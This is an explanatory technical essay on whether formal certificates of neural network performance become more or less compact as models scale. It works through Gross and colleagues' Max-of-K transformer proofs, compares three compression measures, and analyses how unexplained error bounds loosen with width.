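# Whether proofs about neural network behavior become more or less compact as models scale

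## What a certificate is and three ways to measure its compression

A behavioral certificate for a neural network is a proof, checkable by computation, that a particular trained network meets a stated bound on its behavior over a stated set of inputs. The bound might be that the network answers correctly on at least 95% of all possible inputs. The simplest way to get such a certificate is to run the network on every input and count the correct answers. This works for very small networks but is infeasible for language models, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of text a model can read. Researchers have therefore looked for shorter certificates that use knowledge of how the network arrives at its answers. Whether these become more or less compact as models grow is an open question, partly because "compact" has several meanings, and a certificate can become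 more compact in one sense and less compact in another.

Testing on a random sample already gives a good estimate of average performance, but it can miss a rare class of inputs on which the model behaves very badly. A proof that covers every input accounts for these too. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) notes that most earlier formal work on networks proved narrower results, either general properties of a training procedure or local robustness, meaning that small changes to one given input don't change the output. Gross and colleagues set out to prove global bounds for specific trained models, using mechanistic interpretability, the practice of reverse-engineering the algorithm that a network's learned parameters implement.

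### Networks, tokens and context length

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts (Our World in Data, *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems*, 2026). The weights stay fixed after training, so one can state theorems about a trained network as about any other function.

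A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle, and its context length is the number of tokens it reads at once. For each input, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and predicts that the highest-scoring one comes next. The network's width is the count of numbers that represent each token between layers, and its depth is the number of layers.

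DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with publicly downloadable weights, illustrates the size of current models. Its developer, DeepSeek, reports 1.6 trillion parameters and a context length of one million tokens. ApX, a site that collects model specifications, lists a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, a width of 7,168 and 61 layers. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means that each token passes through only a few of the network's many interchangeable blocks and uses only 49 billion of the 1.6 trillion parameters.

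### The proof template

Write $M$ for the network, $x$ for an input, $l$ for its correct label and $D$ for a probability distribution over pairs of labels and inputs. A scoring function $f$ grades the output. If the score is accuracy, $f$ equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gross and colleagues prove theorems of the form

$$\bar{s} = \mathbb{E}_{(l,x)\sim D}\left[f(l, M(x))\right] \ge b,$$

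where $\bar{s}$ is the model's true average score and $b$ is the certified lower bound.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a computation $C$ that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is an argument $Q$ that, for every network $M'$ of the given architecture, $C(M')$ is no larger than the true average score of $M'$. $Q$ does not depend on the particular network. To get a bound $b$ for a network $M$, one runs $C$ on its weights and sets $b = C(M)$. The certificate consists of $Q$ and the trace of this run, the record of every arithmetic step. Because $Q$ is far shorter than even the list of parameters, the length of the trace approximates the length of the whole certificate. Gross and colleagues measure the trace's length in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and also by how fast it grows with the size of the model and its input.

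A small example is a "network" with $n$ on/off inputs, one weight per input and a constant. It answers "yes" when the constant plus the weights of the switched-on inputs exceeds zero. Suppose "yes" is always the right answer. $C$ adds the constant and all the negative weights, then returns 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The argument $Q$ is that the lowest total comes from the input that switches on exactly the negative weights, so if that total is positive, every answer is right. If it isn't, 0 is still a valid lower bound on accuracy. Checking takes about $n$ additions, while the exhaustive method needs $2^n$ runs.

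Researchers in this field often assume the worst about whatever they choose not to compute. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. They set the unexplained parts of the model to the values that hurt performance most, so the resulting score is a lower bound on the model's actual performance.

According to Gross and colleagues, the template extends beyond accuracy on uniformly random inputs to other input distributions, to log-loss (a graded penalty for putting low probability on the right answer) with a little more work, and to upper bounds by exchanging minima and maxima. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview with the lead researcher for the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan raised the worry that an average is the wrong target for anyone who fears rare disasters. Gross replied that these proofs split the inputs into cases and bound each case separately,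 so one can weight the dangerous cases heavily, or require that there be no failures at all, without changing the strategy, though the bound may get much worse. He suggested that a statement about a deployed model could be that, for inputs sampled uniformly up to some length, a second model outputs "no" when asked whether the first model's output is dangerous.

Three conventions determine what counts towards length. First, only checking time counts, not time spent studying the network or searching for the proof. When a certificate uses a matrix decomposition, for instance, Gross and colleagues count only the work of verifying that the factors have the required form and multiply back to the original matrix. Second, they allow any proof system in which checking time is linear in the length of the proof, such as ordinary set theory. Third, they leave out rounding error. $Q$ concerns exact real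 numbers, while computers round, so a complete certificate must subtract two small error terms from $b$. They leave that step to future work and expect existing methods to handle it.

The length of a certificate differs from the size of a description of the network, though the two are easy to confuse. Gross stressed to Filan that a certificate compresses the trace of running the network on every input. If a network computes the maximum of its inputs perfectly, "it computes the maximum" is a very short description of its behavior, but it proves nothing because no step connects it to the weights. An explanation can also be larger than the network and still shorten the trace, if each input involves only a small part of the explanation.

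*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of an explanation's simplicity, which are the number of entities it posits, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. The paper notes that different measures can rank the same explanations differently. Certificate length measures time, so it adds another ranking. Evidence that large networks compress into fewer bits is therefore not by itself evidence that they have short certificates.

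### Enumeration, the empty proof and the line between them

Enumeration, or brute force, is the certificate in which $C$ runs the network on every input and returns the fraction it gets right. $Q$ is trivial because the two sides of the inequality are equal by definition, and the bound is exact: $b = \bar{s}$. But the certificate is long, because $C$ must run the network on all $v^n$ possible inputs, where $v$ is the vocabulary size and $n$ is the context length. For the one-layer models that Gross and colleagues trained to pick the largest of several numbers, the length grows as $v^{n+1} n d$, where $d$ is the width.

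The empty proof is at the other end. It requires no computation, because accuracy is at least 0% by definition, but the bound is vacuous (valid but uninformative).

A proof can also fall between these two extremes without using any understanding of the network. For example, running the network on half of all inputs, chosen from those it gets right, certifies an accuracy of at least 50%. Gross described such proofs to Filan as a straight line that rises from the empty proof to the true accuracy and then goes flat. A certificate reflects some understanding of the network only if it lies above this line, meaning that it proves a better bound with the same amount of computation.

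### Three measures of compression

The question "Does compression improve with scale?" has at least three meanings. Let $L$ be the length of a certificate, $N$ the number of parameters and $T$ the compute needed to run the network once on a full input.

The saving over enumeration is $v^n T / L$, the length of the brute-force certificate divided by the length of the shorter one. This measure makes short certificates look most attractive.

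The certificate's length relative to the model is $L / N$. If this ratio stays roughly constant as networks grow, the certificate is model-sized, and checking it takes about as much computation as reading through the weights a fixed number of times. The ratio could fall only if the checker read a shrinking share of the weights.

Tightness is $b / \bar{s}$, the certified score divided by the true score. Tightness and proof length each mean little alone, because enumeration always reaches a tightness of 1 and the empty proof always has length zero.

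The miniature network shows that the three measures can differ widely. Let the constant be 10, and let half of the weights be $+1$ and half $-1$. With 10 inputs, the worst total is 5, so the short certificate establishes 100% accuracy. With 30 inputs, the worst total is $-5$, and the certificate returns a bound of 0, which the empty proof also gives, although the network answers correctly on 99.98% of inputs. Between those sizes, the nominal saving over enumeration rises from about a thousandfold to about a billionfold, the length relative to the model stays near 1, and tightness falls from perfect to zero.

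A longer certificate fixes this. It goes through the inputs one at a time and tallies how many on/off combinations lead to each possible total. When all weights are $+1$ or $-1$, there are few possible totals, and about $n^2/2$ additions give the exact accuracy. For any other weights, $C$ returns 0, so $Q$ still holds. At 30 inputs, the saving over enumeration is still a factor of around seventy million, and tightness is back to 1. But the length relative to the model is now about 15 and grows with $n$. Under both certificates, the saving grows rapidly simply because its numerator contains $2^n$.

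### Which quantity is growing

"Scale" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the number of parameters or the number of possible inputs. The one-layer models of Gross and colleagues have $nd + 2vd + 4d^2$ parameters, which come from a table of positions, two vocabulary tables and four square matrices. Each additional layer adds its own matrices. The number of possible inputs depends only on vocabulary size and context length.

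| What grows | Number of possible inputs | Number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Context length, by one token | multiplied by $v$ | $d$ more, or none |
| Vocabulary, doubled | multiplied by $2^n$ | the vocabulary tables double |
| Width, doubled | unchanged | up to four times as many |
| Depth, doubled | unchanged | up to twice as many |

The lower half of the table shows that if a developer makes a network wider or deeper without changing its context length, enumeration takes more compute only because each run does. A shorter certificate's relative advantage over enumeration then grows only if its length grows more slowly than the compute for a single run. If its length grows as the square of the parameter count, that advantage would shrink. So parameter growth alone is no reason to expect larger savings, and the very large savings come from longer inputs.

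For current models, the number of possible inputs far exceeds the number of parameters. A vocabulary of 128,000 and a context length of one million allow $128{,}000^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{5.1\text{ million}}$, while a trillion parameters is $10^{12}$. Each additional token of context multiplies the number of inputs by 128,000. It adds one row of 32 numbers to the position table in the small models of Gross and colleagues, and no parameters in models that compute positions by a fixed formula, a common choice.

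This is a recent development. Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* gives the context lengths of OpenAI's models as 512 tokens for GPT-1 in 2018, 2,048 for GPT-3 in 2020, 4,096 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and up to 128,000 for GPT-4 in 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the longest context lengths grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023 (90% interval 10-fold to 50-fold). Its data stop in June 2025, and the longest context in them is Llama 4 Scout's 10 million tokens, released that April.

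The open-weight models of 2026 do not show that pace. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a context window of one million tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has the same context window, with 120 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). *Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) reports training a 314-billion-parameter model at context lengths of up to 256,000 tokens.

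A model with a long context window also may not perform well across all of it. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on two long-context benchmarks falls to 80% at an input length of about 460 tokens. Enumeration still has to cover the full nominal window, including the long inputs on which the true score $\bar{s}$ may be poor.

Language models' parameter counts grew by four orders of magnitude between 2018 and 2022, according to Epoch AI's *machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*. Context length grew only eightfold over the same years in Rickard's list, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. But the number of possible inputs to enumerate still grew far more than the parameter count, because it is exponential in context length. With a fixed vocabulary of 50,000, it rose from about $10^{2{,}400}$ to about $10^{19{,}000}$.

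The DeepSeek models show this contrast within a single family. The comparison page *DeepSeek V4* lists DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) with 671 billion parameters and a context length of 163,840 tokens, and V4-Pro (April 2026) with 1.6 trillion parameters and a context length of 1,048,576 tokens. The parameter count grew 2.4-fold and the context length 6.4-fold. With a constant vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, the number of possible inputs grew by a factor of about $10^{4.5\text{ million}}$.

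Vocabulary size has had the least effect on the number of possible inputs. Gross used 50,000 as a round figure in the interview, and the 2026 models above have about 130,000. With the larger vocabulary, each token adds 5.1 digits to the number of possible inputs instead of 4.7.

### The dataset baseline

Nobody would run the enumeration certificate for such a model, so beating it is a minor achievement. Gross also uses a more demanding comparison. Here the theorem concerns a finite dataset, and the baseline is to run the model once on every item, which takes roughly as many operations as the number of data points times the number of parameters. The target is the number of data points plus the number of parameters, equivalent to one pass over the data and one over the weights.

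DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens. The baseline, one run over that data, takes about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ multiplications, counting only the 49 billion parameters active per token and ignoring the extra computation for long contexts. Gross made the same adjustment for DeepSeek-V3, putting its baseline near that of a 40-billion-parameter model. The target for V4-Pro is about $3.4 \times 10^{13}$ steps, so the largest possible saving on this comparison is a factor of about fifty billion. This factor grows with scale if developers increase data and parameters in tandem, because the baseline then grows as the square of the parameter count while the target grows linearly.

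The two baselines prove different theorems. Running the model over its training data establishes how well it performs on that data. The accuracy this run guarantees over all possible million-token inputs is indistinguishable from zero, because it covers only about $10^{13}$ of the $10^{5.1\text{ million}}$ cases. Certificate lengths are therefore comparable only when the certificates cover the same set of inputs.

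Suppose someone produced a certificate over all million-token inputs for a model with $10^{12}$ parameters and a true accuracy of 90%. The certificate takes $10^{24}$ operations to check, a trillion times the size of the model, and establishes an accuracy of only 1%. Partial enumeration could establish the same 1% with a hundredth of the operations of full enumeration, so measuring against it shortens the saving factor by two digits out of about 5.1 million. Now suppose the next model has twice the context length, and its certificate is ten times longer relative to the model and half as tight. The saving over enumeration still grows by another 5.1 million digits.

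## Growth with input length: the Max-of-K transformers

In one experiment, Gross and colleagues measured how certificate length changes as inputs get longer. They trained small networks to output the largest of $K$ numbers, with $K$ set to 4, 5, 10 or 20, and applied the same proof strategies to each. Between $K=4$ and $K=20$, enumeration becomes about $2^{101}$ times longer, while their main alternative becomes only 16 times longer. But the network grows by just 6% over this range, and the certified accuracy falls from 95% to 88%.

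### The networks and the task

Most current language models are transformers. A standard transformer layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which applies a nonlinear function to each token separately. The Max-of-K transformers have one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. Their width is 32, and their vocabulary is the integers from 0 to 63. An input is a sequence of $K$ integers, so $K$ is the context length, and the right answer is the largest of them.

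Gross and colleagues chose such a small setting because formal verification takes a lot of work even for ordinary software, and they first wanted to know whether any proof about a trained transformer could improve on enumeration. They trained 151 models that differ only in their random seed. At $K=4$, each model was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. On average, the models answer 99.92% of all four-number sequences correctly. Four is the largest $K$ for which the team could enumerate every sequence, so they estimated accuracy on longer inputs by sampling.

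### How the networks find the largest number

The network reads its answer off at the last position in the sequence. The token there is the query token, $q$. The attention head gives every position $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$, which depends on the query token, on the token $t_i$ at that position and slightly on the position itself:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{A_{q,t_i} + B_{q,i}}}{\sum_{k} e^{A_{q,t_k} + B_{q,k}}}.$$

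This formula is the softmax function. It makes all weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The score of each possible answer $j$ is then

$$\ell_j = S_{q,j} + \sum_{i} \alpha_i \left(W_{t_i,j} + R_{i,j}\right),$$

and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. The five letters $A$, $B$, $S$, $W$ and $R$ stand for tables of numbers that one gets by multiplying the network's weight matrices together. $A$ and $B$ determine where the head attends. $W$ and $R$ contain what each token and each position adds to the answer scores when the head attends to it. $S$ is the direct path, which bypasses the head and depends only on the query token.

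Gross and colleagues found a simple algorithm in these tables. In the attention table $A$, the entries barely depend on the query token, and they rise by about 1.24 whenever the attended number rises by 1. Because softmax exponentiates the entries, each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. In the copying table $W$, the largest entry in nearly every row is the one for the token itself, so attending to a 50 mostly raises the score of the answer 50. The rows for numbers below about 7 are exceptions, but they matter only when every number in the sequence is that small, which happens in about 0.01% of four-number sequences. The entries of the other three tables are small.

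Given the sequence 12, 50, 49, 3, for example, such a network puts about 77% of its attention on the 50, 23% on the 49 and almost none on the rest. It then copies mostly from the 50 and answers correctly.

### The cubic certificate

In the interview with Filan, Gross explained that he starts with a target proof length, such as the cube of the vocabulary size, and then works out how finely he can divide the inputs into cases without exceeding it. A cubic length allows one case for every combination of three tokens, but it isn't obvious that three tokens are enough for sequences of 20.

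The certificate first computes the five tables, which it does only once. This computation stays within the cubic limit because the width is smaller than the vocabulary. Splitting the network into these paths introduces no error, because the formula for $\ell_j$ is exact. Let $m$ be the largest number in a sequence. The network is right if $\ell_j - \ell_m$ is negative for every wrong answer $j$, so the certificate must find an upper bound on this difference.

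The next step reduces all sequences to a few simple ones. Fix the largest number $m$, the query token $q$ and a wrong answer $j$. Suppose that $c$ of the remaining positions hold numbers smaller than $m$, and ignore the effects of position for now. Write $w_i$ for the exponentiated attention entry of the $i$-th smaller number, and $u_i = W_{t_i,j} - W_{t_i,m}$ for how much it favors the wrong answer over the right one. The head's contribution to $\ell_j - \ell_m$ is

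$$s = \frac{G + \sum_{i=1}^{c} w_i u_i}{H + \sum_{i=1}^{c} w_i},$$

where $G$ and $H$ are the corresponding sums for the query token and the copies of $m$. If all $c$ positions held the same number $t_i$, the contribution would instead be

$$s_i = \frac{G + c\, w_i u_i}{H + c\, w_i}.$$

A little algebra connects the two:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{i} (H + c\,w_i)\, s_i}{\sum_{i} (H + c\,w_i)}.$$

So $s$ is a weighted average of the $s_i$ and can't exceed the largest of them. If the network is right whenever the $c$ positions hold copies of a single number, it is also right for every mixture of those numbers. Gross and colleagues call such single-number sequences "pure". A pure sequence has at most three distinct tokens: the largest number, the query token and one other. They prove the corresponding result with position effects included and describe it as a convexity property of softmax.

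Holding the largest number fixed is essential. Because the head computes a weighted average, a cruder argument could take the worst case to be the one where all the weight falls on the most harmful token. This argument is valid but yields a bound of 0%, since a network that puts no attention on the largest number gets the answer wrong.

Order still matters a little, because $B$ and $R$ depend on position. The query token stays last, but the other tokens can appear in up to $(K-1)!$ orders. Gross and colleagues prove that in the worst order, all copies of the third token occupy either the positions that attract the most attention or those that attract the least, which leaves two orders to check. For the position table $R$, they add its worst value over all positions.

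Looping over the wrong answers $j$ as well would add a fourth token and exceed the budget, so the certificate takes the worst $j$ separately for the direct path and for each token. The resulting worst case may combine effects that no real input could produce together, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

The last step is counting. For each choice of $m$, $q$ and $c$, let $p$ be the number of third tokens that pass the test. The certificate then counts

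$$\binom{K-1}{c}\, p^{\,c}$$

sequences as correct, because there are $\binom{K-1}{c}$ ways to place the smaller numbers and $p$ safe choices for each. Adding these counts up and dividing by $v^K$ gives the certified accuracy.

### Why the exponential disappears

Enumeration runs the network on $v^K$ sequences. The number of operations per run grows as $vKd$, so the total grows as $v^{K+1}Kd$. The cubic certificate covers about $v^2$ pairs of largest number and query token, $v$ possible third tokens and up to $K$ values of $c$. Each of these $v^3K$ cases needs a softmax over $K$ positions, so the total grows as $v^3K^2$, and the context length $K$ is no longer in the exponent.

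The insight that makes this possible is that the network gets its answer by attending to one token. The other tokens matter only because they compete for attention, so a proof doesn't have to consider every combination of them. Gross and colleagues point out that the cubic certificate uses hardly any other understanding of the network, not even the fact that attention increases with the size of the number.

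They also measure how much each strategy leaves unexplained by counting the free numbers needed to describe the network's behavior if the proof's structural assumptions hold. Enumeration treats the network as an arbitrary function from sequences to answer scores, which has $v^{K+1}$ free numbers, or $2^{30}$ at $K=4$ and $2^{126}$ at $K=20$. The count for the cubic certificate is about $2^{14}$ at every $K$, mostly from three $64 \times 64$ tables.

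The convexity theorems also apply to other tasks in which the answer is one of the items in the input, which the paper calls element retrieval tasks. They would not help in the same way with deciding whether the sum of the numbers is even, because every number affects that answer and there is no single token to hold fixed while treating the others as competitors.

### How the three measures change with K

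The table below gives the results for the cubic certificate. The operation counts are rounded to the nearest power of two, and the accuracies are averages over the 151 models. The last row is from a separate run with a vocabulary of 128.

| $K$ | Vocabulary | Parameters | Enumeration | Cubic certificate | Saving | Length relative to model | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
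| 4 | 64 | 8,320 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{25}$ | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ | 95.3% | 0.954 |
| 5 | 64 | 8,352 | $2^{54}$ | $2^{26}$ | $2^{28}$ | $2^{13}$ | 94.1% | 0.942 |
| 10 | 64 | 8,512 | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ | $2^{58}$ | $2^{15}$ | 91.4% | 0.915 |
| 20 | 64 | 8,832 | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ | $2^{119}$ | $2^{16}$ | 88.4% | 0.888 |
| 10 | 128 | 12,608 | $2^{96}$ | $2^{31}$ | $2^{65}$ | $2^{17}$ | 88.2% | 0.884 |

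The saving over enumeration rises from about four million to about $2^{119}$. Gross and colleagues computed the bounds for 5, 10 and 20 numbers in under two minutes. They estimated that enumeration at $K=20$ would take about $2^{70}$ times as much compute as training GPT-3. Speaking to Filan, Gross gave a much lower figure, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. Both estimates could be right only if GPT-4 had taken $2^{70}$ times as much compute as GPT-3, so the spoken one is best read as a loose illustration.

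The paper's enumeration counts may be too high. There are $2^{120}$ sequences of 20 numbers, so a total of $2^{148}$ implies $2^{28}$ operations per run, but passing 20 tokens through 8,832 parameters should take only about $2^{18}$. An earlier version of the paper gave $2^{40}$ for enumeration at $K=4$, which fits this lower estimate. That version also gave a cubic bound of 98.5% instead of 95.3%. With the lower estimate, the saving would still rise from about $2^{15}$ at $K=4$ to $2^{109}$ at $K=20$.

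The certificate is much larger than the model, and the gap widens as the input length $K$ increases. The certificate's length grows roughly with the square of $K$, while the model hardly grows. Checking the certificate takes about 4,000 operations per parameter at $K=4$ and about 60,000 at $K=20$.

Tightness also falls, from 0.954 to 0.888, and the counting rule suggests one reason. Take sequences whose largest number is 50, and suppose that 49 is the only third token that fails the test. With two smaller numbers in the sequence, the certificate counts $(49/50)^2$, or 96%, of the combinations as correct. With 18 smaller numbers, it counts only $(49/50)^{18}$, or 70%. It rejects every sequence that contains even one 49, although a real network may correctly handle a single 49 among much smaller numbers.

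The test also gets harder. If attention falls off at the rate found in the four-number models, a single 50 gets 63% of the attention when the sequence also has two copies of 49, but only 16% when it has 18. Random sequences almost never contain 18 copies of the second-largest number, but the pure sequences in the proof do.

Certified accuracy also varies more across seeds at larger $K$, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points at $K=5$ and 4.0 at $K=20$. With 151 models, the average is still precise to within a fraction of a point, so random variation between seeds does not explain the decline.

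Doubling the vocabulary at $K=10$ makes the cubic certificate eight times as long, as expected from the $v^3$ term, and the model about 1.5 times as large. The saving rises from $2^{58}$ to $2^{65}$, and tightness drops by about three points. A larger vocabulary has the same effect as a longer input on all three measures.

Gross and colleagues trained new models for each $K$, but all have one layer, one head and a width of 32, and all solve the same problem with the same kind of algorithm. The results therefore measure what happens when the input space grows while the network stays nearly the same. They provide no evidence about wider or deeper networks, or about networks that learn more complicated algorithms as their inputs get longer.

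### Shorter certificates and what they cost

Because the cubic certificate is so long relative to the model, Gross and colleagues also looked for shorter ones. They tested 100 sub-cubic variants, whose length grows with the square of the vocabulary size $v$. At that length, each case can involve only two tokens, and no step can take $v$ operations for each of $v^2$ pairs.

To eliminate the third token, the variants group together all numbers at least some gap $g$ below the largest one and assume the group's worst attention entry and worst copying row, even if these belong to different numbers. This works because attention falls off so quickly for smaller numbers that, beyond a small gap, it hardly matters which numbers the sequence contains. In the four-number model that the team studied most closely, attending to the largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 points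 over any other. A number one below the largest can typically add about 13 points to a wrong answer, but a number three below can typically add only 1.1, and a number four below only 0.3.

The certificate treats sequences with a second-largest number inside the gap as errors. In the same model, these are about 6.9% of all sequences. Finding the best gaps by the obvious method takes longer than enumeration, but this search doesn't count towards certificate length because the certificate only needs to store the gaps and check that they work.

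The two-token budget also forces the proof to bound several parts of the network separately. Suppose that one part contributes $f(x,y)$ and another $g(y,z)$. Minimizing each on its own allows the shared token $y$ to take a different value in each part, which can make the total look much worse than it ever is. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss with what they call the mean+diff trick. They average $f$ over $x$ to get $\bar{f}(y)$ and move this average into the other term:

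$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y) + g(y,z)] \;\ge\; \min_{y,z}\,[\bar{f}(y) + g(y,z)] + \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y) - \bar{f}(y)].$$

If $f$ varies mostly with $y$, the last term is close to zero and the bound is only slightly loose. Computing the right-hand side never involves all three tokens at once.

The remaining work is multiplying matrices to get the tables, which takes about $v^2d$ operations for each large table. For the attention table, low-rank certificates avoid this by using only its dominant pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 600 times as strong as the next one. They then add an upper limit on the rest that takes little computation. The same approach works for the direct path. The most extreme variants handle these parts with a number of operations proportional to $vd$, about the size of the vocabulary tables.

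The following table shows the average certified accuracy, in percent, as the proofs become more economical.

| Certificate | $K=5$ | $K=10$ | $K=20$ | $K=10$, vocabulary 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 94.1 | 91.4 | 88.4 | 88.2 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 62.2 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 40.5 | 53.9 | 48.6 | 39.0 |
| Low-rank attention | 68.2 | 65.7 | 54.7 | 59.4 |
| Low-rank direct path | 64.9 | 63.9 | 53.8 | 60.7 |
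| Low-rank attention and direct path | 62.8 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 59.5 |
| Attention in about $vd$ steps | 35.4 | 39.2 | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| Attention and direct path in about $vd$ steps | 33.5 | 39.0 | 32.1 | 38.4 |

Moving from three tokens to two at $K=5$ cuts the number of operations from $2^{26}$ to $2^{22}$ and lowers the certified accuracy by 24 percentage points. At $K=20$ it cuts the number of operations by a factor of 32 and lowers the certified accuracy by 32 points. Replacing the attention table with its dominant pattern then lowers the accuracy by only one to three points more. The large drop comes when the proof also avoids multiplying out the leftover parts of the attention matrices, because it must then assume that their small errors all add up in the worst way.

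The certified bound depends heavily on the method used to bound the leftovers. At $K=5$, the low-rank attention certificate achieves 68.2% with the team's best inequalities but only 33.5% using just the size of the largest leftover pattern. The same shortcut on the direct path makes the bound practically zero.

Some of the variation between seeds reflects how well the explanation fits each model. With this simpler error bound, certificates tend to be tighter for models whose attention table is closer to a single pattern. This closeness explains 37% of the variance in tightness at $K=5$ and 22% at $K=20$. Certificates of the same length can therefore differ in tightness between two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy.

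The last reductions in the table save little in practice, because the terms that every variant shares dominate the total for networks this small. At $K=5$, the variants in the bottom two rows need about $2^{21}$ operations, compared with $2^{22}$ for the plain sub-cubic certificate. At $K=20$, all the sub-cubic variants need about $2^{24}$.

Like the cubic certificate, the sub-cubic certificates get longer relative to the model as $K$ grows, from about 500 operations per parameter at $K=5$ to about 1,900 at $K=20$. But their tightness doesn't always fall with $K$. The certified accuracy in the bottom row rises from 28.3% at $K=4$ to 39.0% at $K=10$, then falls to 32.1% at $K=20$. The shortest certificates are poor at every size, with no steady trend.

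All 100 variants multiply out the copying table $W$. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound it with less computation, partly, they say, because they don't understand how the network copies 64 different tokens through a space of only 32 dimensions. That step takes about $v^2d$ operations, while the vocabulary tables contain $2vd$ parameters. If the vocabulary $v$ grows and the width $d$ stays the same, even the shortest of these certificates must become longer relative to the model.

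## How small unexplained errors add up with width and depth

The shortest Max-of-K certificates lost most of their accuracy where they used worst-case bounds in place of a matrix multiplication. These bounds cover the unexplained parts of the network, which researchers call the residue or structureless noise. In the actual networks, those parts are small and mostly cancel out. Larger networks have more of them in every layer and more layers that pass errors on, so the gap between the worst case and the network's actual behavior can grow with scale. This is the main reason to expect certificates to get worse as models grow.

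### The leftovers of the attention table

In the Max-of-K networks, the attention table is the product of four weight matrices, divided by a constant. The outer two matrices hold 32 entries for each of the 64 numbers, and the inner two are 32 by 32. Gross and colleagues used singular value decomposition to write the product as a sum of patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. A pattern's singular value measures its strength. Across the 151 models, the strongest pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", has a singular value of about 7,800, while the next strongest has a singular value of about 13.

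A proof can't use the first pattern and ignore the others until it bounds the error they could cause. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest one or two patterns from each of the four matrices and computed every product that involves a removed pattern. That leaves one term, the product of the four leftover matrices, whose entries look like random noise. This term can shift the comparison between two numbers by at most the largest difference between two entries in the same row. The true value of that difference averages about 2. On the same scale, the dominant pattern separates neighboring numbers by about 7, so the leftovers are too small to change which of two numbers gets more attention.

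Finding the true value requires multiplying the four matrices. The table below compares this with methods that use less computation or multiply in a different order. As before, $v$ is the vocabulary size and $d$ is the width.

| How the certificate bounds the leftovers | Work grows as | Bound | Bound divided by true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | $v^2d$ | 2.0 | 1 |
| Multiply them into two matrices, then add up absolute values | $vd^2$ | 7.9 | 4 |
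| Largest singular value of the whole product | $vd^2$ | 11.8 | 6 |
| Largest singular value of each matrix, multiplied together | $vd^2$ | 46.8 | 24 |
| Absolute values, one matrix at a time | $vd$ | 97 | 52 |
| Root of the summed squares of each matrix, multiplied together | $vd$ | 2,670 | 1,300 |

The bounds of 7.9 and 97 come from the one model that the team studied most closely, where the true value is 1.85. The other bounds are averages over all the models.

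The separate bounds are loose because each matrix's largest singular value measures the most that matrix can stretch any vector. The product of the four values is a tight bound only if the vector each matrix stretches most comes out pointing in the direction the next matrix stretches most. The four values alone can't rule out this alignment, but multiplying the matrices themselves does, because each entry of the product already sums its positive and negative terms.

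With a separation of 7 per unit of difference between two numbers, a bound of 47 lets a certificate guarantee that the larger number gets more attention only if the two are at least 7 apart. With a bound of 97, they must be about 14 apart. A bound of 2,670 guarantees nothing, since the numbers only go up to 63. These looser bounds are why certified accuracy on four-number sequences fell from 68% to 32% when the certificate handled attention in about $vd$ steps.

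Multiplying out is feasible here because $v$ is 64. But it takes about $v/2$ multiplications per parameter in the vocabulary tables, or about 65,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's vocabulary. To keep a certificate model-sized, we must therefore avoid multiplying out and either accept one of the bounds from the bottom of the table or find a reason why the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues had no such reason for these matrices, and they speculate that in many cases no short, understandable one exists.

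### Why the gap grows with width

Each number that a matrix multiplication produces is a sum of about $d$ products, so it also adds up about $d$ errors. Suppose that there are $n$ errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$, each equal to $+e$ or $-e$ with equal probability. The average square of their sum is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[e_i^2] + \sum_{i \ne j} \mathbb{E}[e_i e_j].$$

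The first part equals $ne^2$. If the errors are independent, every term in the second part is zero, and the sum is typically about $e\sqrt{n}$. If all the errors have the same sign, the sum is $en$. A proof that uses only the size of each error can only bound the sum by $en$, which is too large by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ when the errors are independent. This factor is about 6 at a width of 32 and about 85 at a width of 7,168, the width of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

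Multiplying a chain of matrices widens the gap between the worst case and the typical case. Each entry in the product of the four leftover matrices is a sum over $32 \times 32 \times 32 = 32{,}768$ paths, so the worst case exceeds the typical case by a factor of up to $\sqrt{32{,}768}$, or about 181. The measured factor of 52 is smaller, partly because the paths differ in size and partly because the true value is already the largest difference in the whole table rather than a typical one. If all three inner dimensions were 7,168, the factor could reach about 600,000. An attention head in a large model usually passes through a narrower space, and with a middle dimension of 128 the factor could reach about 80,000.

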